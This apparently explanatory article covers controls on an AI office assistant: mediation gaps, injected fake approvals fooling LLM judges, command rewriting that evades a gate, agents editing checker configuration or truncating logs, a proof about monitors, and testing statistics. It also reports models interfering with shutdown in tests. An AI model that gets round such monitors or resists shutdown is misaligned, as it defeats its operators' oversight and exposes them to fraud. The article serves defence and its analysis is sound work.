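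Permission rules and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, including writing files and reading credentials, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, the one kernel-level product in the experiment, also checked seven actions and missed eight, including every tool call. Toyoda and colleagues say their runs confirm the table, but the table credits the kernel with covering tool calls, and ActPlane checked none. They explain that a kernel control covers only the operations its developers have connected it to. Only one action was missed by both set-ups, so running them together would have checked 14 of the 15.

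An action counts as "checked" if it went through a control, even if the control made the wrong decision. A kernel control receives file names and network addresses but not the contents of a request, so it couldn't add up payments to enforce the €5,000 cap. It could make sure that only the payment program connects to the bank, and that program could enforce the cap.

Complete mediation can require the owner to close some routes that the assistant used for legitimate work. Someone also has to look for new routes after each update. An update can also stop a control from working, since ActPlane failed to load on two other kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

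### Text that the checker treats as an instruction

The text being judged can influence a language model used as a checker. A false claim of an administrator's approval influenced most of Ray's judges. Dongol (2026) proves in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that marking text as untrusted guarantees nothing on its own if the model ignores the marking.

A stronger defence is to keep data separate from commands. The harness can give the checker fixed fields, such as an account number, an amount and a date, and reject any field in the wrong format. A field that must contain a number can't contain an instruction. However, a checker that receives only an account number and an amount can't detect that the email behind the payment looks like fraud. Free text, such as a drafted reply, doesn't fit into fixed fields.

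Fixed rules avoid the problem because they match patterns and never follow instructions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) describes a gate called OATS that sorts each shell command into one of 33 classes, such as reading credentials or deleting data, and applies the operator's policy for that class. If a command matches several patterns, OATS applies the policy for the most severe class. Commands that match none go into a general class, so every command is subject to a policy. Each check takes about 68 milliseconds. OATS includes a small language model, but it only writes explanations after the gate has decided.

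Fixed rules can fail because one action can take many forms. Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands without changing their effect and tested whether OATS still rated them severely enough. It did so for 75% of the 59 rewrites, or 52% if each of the eight rewriting methods counts equally. It missed every case in the group where the danger came from a series of commands, because it examines one command at a time.

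### Settings, logs and keys within the model's reach

A correct check is useless if the agent can switch it off. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that, in tests, some language models interfered with a mechanism meant to shut them down. The defence is to separate privileges so that the account the agent runs under can't change the checker's settings, edit its logs or read its keys.

Taneja and Weber acknowledge that OATS lacks this separation. It runs on the agent's own machine, and an agent with shell access could edit the configuration that activates it. OATS does protect its log. Each entry contains a digest (a short code calculated from the entry's contents), the previous entry's digest, and a signature made with the operator's key. If someone changes an old entry, its digest no longer matches the copy stored in the next entry.

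This reveals tampering afterwards but doesn't prevent it, and works only if the agent can't obtain the key. The operator also needs to keep the latest digest somewhere else, or the agent could delete the newest entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid.

A payment service on another machine should hold the bank credentials, so that the office assistant can request a transfer but can't make one. The service applies the cap, which would hold even if the assistant disabled every check on its own machine. This adds a second system to maintain, and the owner has to sign in there to change the cap.

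Logging every decision also takes up storage and can slow the checks. OATS stores about 12 kilobytes per check. When Taneja and Weber put all the records in one store, the speed fell from about 67 checks a second to under 20 within the first 15,000 checks. An office assistant makes far fewer checks than that, but its log can still eventually fill a disk, and the checker must then block payments rather than let them through unrecorded.

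### Content that the classifier misjudges

A classifier always has some error rate, so the builder can only reduce it and limit the harm from each miss.

Suppose the judge misses 5% of violations, and its errors are independent. If someone makes 20 different attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A limit of three attempts would reduce this to 14%, but an honest supplier who sets off three false alarms would have to wait for a person. A fraudster can write from several addresses, so the harness should also count attempts to obtain the same employee's data, whoever makes them.

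The error rate in a test may be much lower than the rate under attack. Dongol cites experiments by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks that adapted to the defence got past twelve published defences. The papers introducing most of those defences had reported almost no successful attacks.

The owner can limit the harm by giving the assistant access only to the data it needs for its work. For example, an assistant that can't open the personnel file can't copy a home address from it, whatever the judge decides.

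### What a refusal gives away

Blocking an action changes what the agent does next, partly because the refusal conveys information. As Chinaei points out, a refusal can reveal that a record exists and is protected, even if it discloses none of the contents. If the assistant tells a supplier that it can't discuss an employee's medical leave, the supplier learns that she is on medical leave.

A series of refusals can reveal a lot, even if each one reveals very little. Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so k answers can distinguish up to 2ᵏ possibilities, or up to 1,024 with ten answers.

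The harness can reduce this leak by giving the same short refusal whether a record is protected or doesn't exist, and sending the full reason only to the owner's log. It can also pause the run after several refusals until a person reviews them. ARM's block on the call after a refusal serves the same purpose.

The drawback is that the assistant can't plan around a limit it doesn't know about. For each rule, the owner can decide whether to explain a refusal by considering who might learn the reason and what it would tell them. A supplier already knows how much money it has received today, so the remaining allowance would reveal little beyond the cap. But a detailed refusal about a personnel record could reveal something private about the employee.

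### A machine-checked proof about an agent and its monitor

Tests can sample only some of the ways a model might behave, but Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, allows proofs that cover a worst-case model working under a monitor. The proof assistant Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical arguments, has verified every step.

The proofs concern a restricted kind of agent. A trusted planner fixes the steps of the task before the agent reads any outside text. Every tool call and outside text must then pass through the monitor. The model may follow instructions in any text it has read, and the attacker chooses which ones it follows and when.

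Dongol compares this agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys outside text. Suppose two runs, r₁ and r₂, have different secrets, σ₁ and σ₂. The runs leak the difference between the secrets if

inputs(r₁) = inputs(r₂) and observations(r₁) ≠ observations(r₂)

where the inputs are what the attacker sends and the observations are what the attacker receives. An agent is relatively secure if the reference agent could also leak every difference that it leaks.

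Suppose the plan is to tell any supplier its invoice's payment date on request. An email that tricks the assistant into sending that date leaks nothing new, because an honest question would have produced the same answer. But if an email can make the assistant add an employee's home address, the assistant isn't relatively secure, because an honest question wouldn't have revealed that address.

The main result, the fence theorem, concerns a monitor that withdraws tools when the agent first reads outside text and never gives them back. If the monitor withdraws every tool that an outside instruction could call, the agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan and whichever texts the model obeys. Roughly, the argument is:

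1. Before the first outside text arrives, the context contains no outside instruction to obey.
2. When the text arrives, the monitor withdraws the tools.
3. If the model then obeys the text and requests a call, the monitor refuses it, and the attacker observes nothing.
4. The planned steps continue as they would have done anyway, so the attacker observes the same messages as from the reference agent.

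The theorem assumes complete mediation, so it doesn't establish that a real harness has no routes around the monitor. It also assumes that each outside instruction leads to a single call, that the attacker can't observe refusals or precise timing, and that the moments when the model obeys don't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers. It covers leaks but not other harm, such as a payment to the wrong account. It doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses every call as it goes along, such as the office assistant, so the owner would have to rebuild the assistant around fixed plans to use the theorem.

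The fence also severely limits what an assistant can do. An assistant that lost its mail tool on reading an email could never reply to one. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, since even a monitor that refuses every call counts as secure. One partial solution is to start a new session for each email and restore the tools only after the harness has erased the previous email from the model's context.

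Dongol also proved or refuted relative security for 25 small example agents. Several pairs of them differ only in when or how precisely the monitor applies a restriction:

| Restriction | Secure version | Version that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the mail tool | Before the first outside text | After it |
| Allow only one message | The agent has already sent it when outside text arrives | The agent can still send it |
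| Ask a person to approve | The person approves the exact message | The person approves the sending of one message |
| Give the tool back | In a new session | While the old email is still in the context |

The office assistant should ask its owner to approve "€3,000 to this account for this invoice", and the harness should refuse anything else. If he approved "one payment", a misled model could use the approval for a different payment. Even approving the exact message is secure only if the attacker can't time the replies.

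One of Dongol's agents is secure with either of two tools but leaks when it has both, so adding a tool means checking the whole agent again. The basic definition of relative security can also allow a large leak. Suppose the plan lets a supplier guess a secret amount and tells the supplier whether the guess is right. An agent that sends the entire amount still counts as relatively secure, because for any two amounts, some guess would have distinguished them. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rules this out, and the fence theorem also holds under it.

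### ARYA's claim of a kernel that cannot be bypassed

Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) make a much broader claim in *ARYA*, which describes an AI system with an "Unfireable Safety Kernel" that "cannot be turned off, bypassed, or circumvented by any component of the system". This kernel is a separate program that authorises actions, not the core of an operating system. It runs in its own process with its own cryptographic keys, and any operation that changes something needs a signed token from it.

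This is a sensible design, and it directly addresses the problem of separate privileges. The evidence for the claim is much weaker. Dobrin and Chmiel report that the kernel blocked all 40 attempts to bypass it and that the system scored 100% on an "AI Safety Index". They are the chief executive and chief technology officer of ARYA Labs, which makes the system. They name no outside evaluator for either result and leave the detailed method to their own companion paper.

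They cite the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, for the index. But its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) covers practices such as risk assessment and whistleblowing policies, which software can't have. ARYA Labs isn't among the eight companies in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) or the nine in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), where the best grade was a C+. The 100% is probably the company's own score on a test it based on the index or named after it.

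If the 40 blocked attempts were a random sample of all possible attempts, the kernel could still fail against as many as 7% of all attempts. Dobrin and Chmiel also say that the system uses formal verification and report how fast it runs, but they don't state exactly which properties it proves.

A follow-up, *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026), explains that the developers built the authorisation rules into the kernel's program file, so an agent that can run code in its own process can't use that ability to change how the kernel verifies a signature. A separate background program looks for permitted actions that did not take the expected route. This is a good precaution, but it is needed only if actions can take another route.

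To justify the claim "cannot be bypassed", ARYA Labs would need to say what it assumes an attacker controls and list every route to an effect. It would then have to prove that whatever carries out the action at the end of each route rejects requests without a valid token, that the kernel's code matches its specification, and that the operating system protects the kernel's memory and keys. Outsiders would also need access to the proofs and the code.

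Proofs of this kind are possible for small systems. *safeL4* (2026) cites a 2013 proof by Murray and colleagues that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, enforces limits on the flow of information. Even a proof like that depends on assumptions, for example that the hardware works correctly.

### How to test an override

The owner of an office assistant is unlikely to prove any of this, but he can test for most of the same weaknesses. He should use a copy of the system with a test bank account and work through these steps:

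1. List the paths. Toyoda and colleagues' 15 are a good starting point. For each one, write down which component checks or blocks it, or why the assistant doesn't have it.
2. Confirm that the checker is running. Send a harmless request that the rules must refuse, and continue only when the refusal appears in the log. Toyoda and colleagues do this before every run, because a checker that is still starting up would seem to miss everything.
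3. Send a test action along each path. Compare the checker's log with an independent record, such as the test account's bank statement.
4. Inject faults. Crash the checker, delay its answer past the time limit, garble the answer, fill the disk that holds the log and let a key expire. After each fault, request a payment that the rules would normally allow. It should not go through.
5. Remove the checker completely and request the payment again. If the money moves, the system doesn't fail closed.
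6. Time the stop. Press it while the model is writing, during a long tool call and while a background job is running. Measure the time until the last effect in the independent record, not until the screen says "stopped", and keep the longest result.

The payment in the fourth and fifth steps has to be permitted, because another rule might block a forbidden payment and hide the fault. A few runs of these steps are enough if the outcome doesn't depend on the model or on timing. The owner should repeat the whole procedure whenever the model, the harness or the operating system changes.

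Checks that involve a model or classifier need many more runs, and a run counts only if it tests the check. Taneja and Weber ran a live agent on tasks whose instructions included a forbidden action. At first, the agent attempted such an action in only 4 of 54 runs. The gate stopped all four, but its true success rate could still have been as low as 40%. They later changed the set-up, mainly by letting permitted commands actually run, and the agent attempted a forbidden action in 23 of 53 runs. The gate stopped all 23, which raised the lower limit to 85%.

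### What 300 clean trials prove

If a check fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A check that failed 1% of the time would have a 4.9% chance of showing no failures in 300 trials. A single failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. Taneja and Weber use the same calculation to criticise the common practice of trusting an agent with a type of action after ten clean approvals, which is also the default in their own product.

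The trials have to be independent. If the owner sends the same payment request to a fixed rule 300 times, he has run one test, because the rule gives the same answer each time. Sending 300 slightly different versions of one email isn't much better.

The bound, like the guarantee from conformal calibration, doesn't cover an adversary, who chooses cases unlike the sample. If one message in 10,000 would get past the judge, a random sample of 300 would contain no failures 97% of the time. But anyone who finds a message that works can send it again, and for that person the failure rate is close to 100%. A larger random sample wouldn't solve this, because the attacker needs only one exception and can keep looking for it.

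Better evidence comes from hiring skilled people to attack the system. They should know the rules and be free to change their approach after each refusal. The owner should record how many hours they spent and what access they had, because a failure to defeat the override means little without those details.

They may still miss something that a fraudster finds later, so the payment service should also limit the total loss. With only the €5,000 cap on each recipient, a fraudster with ten accounts could take €50,000 in a day. A daily limit of €15,000 across all recipients would cap the day's loss at that amount, but it would also delay some invoices on busy days.
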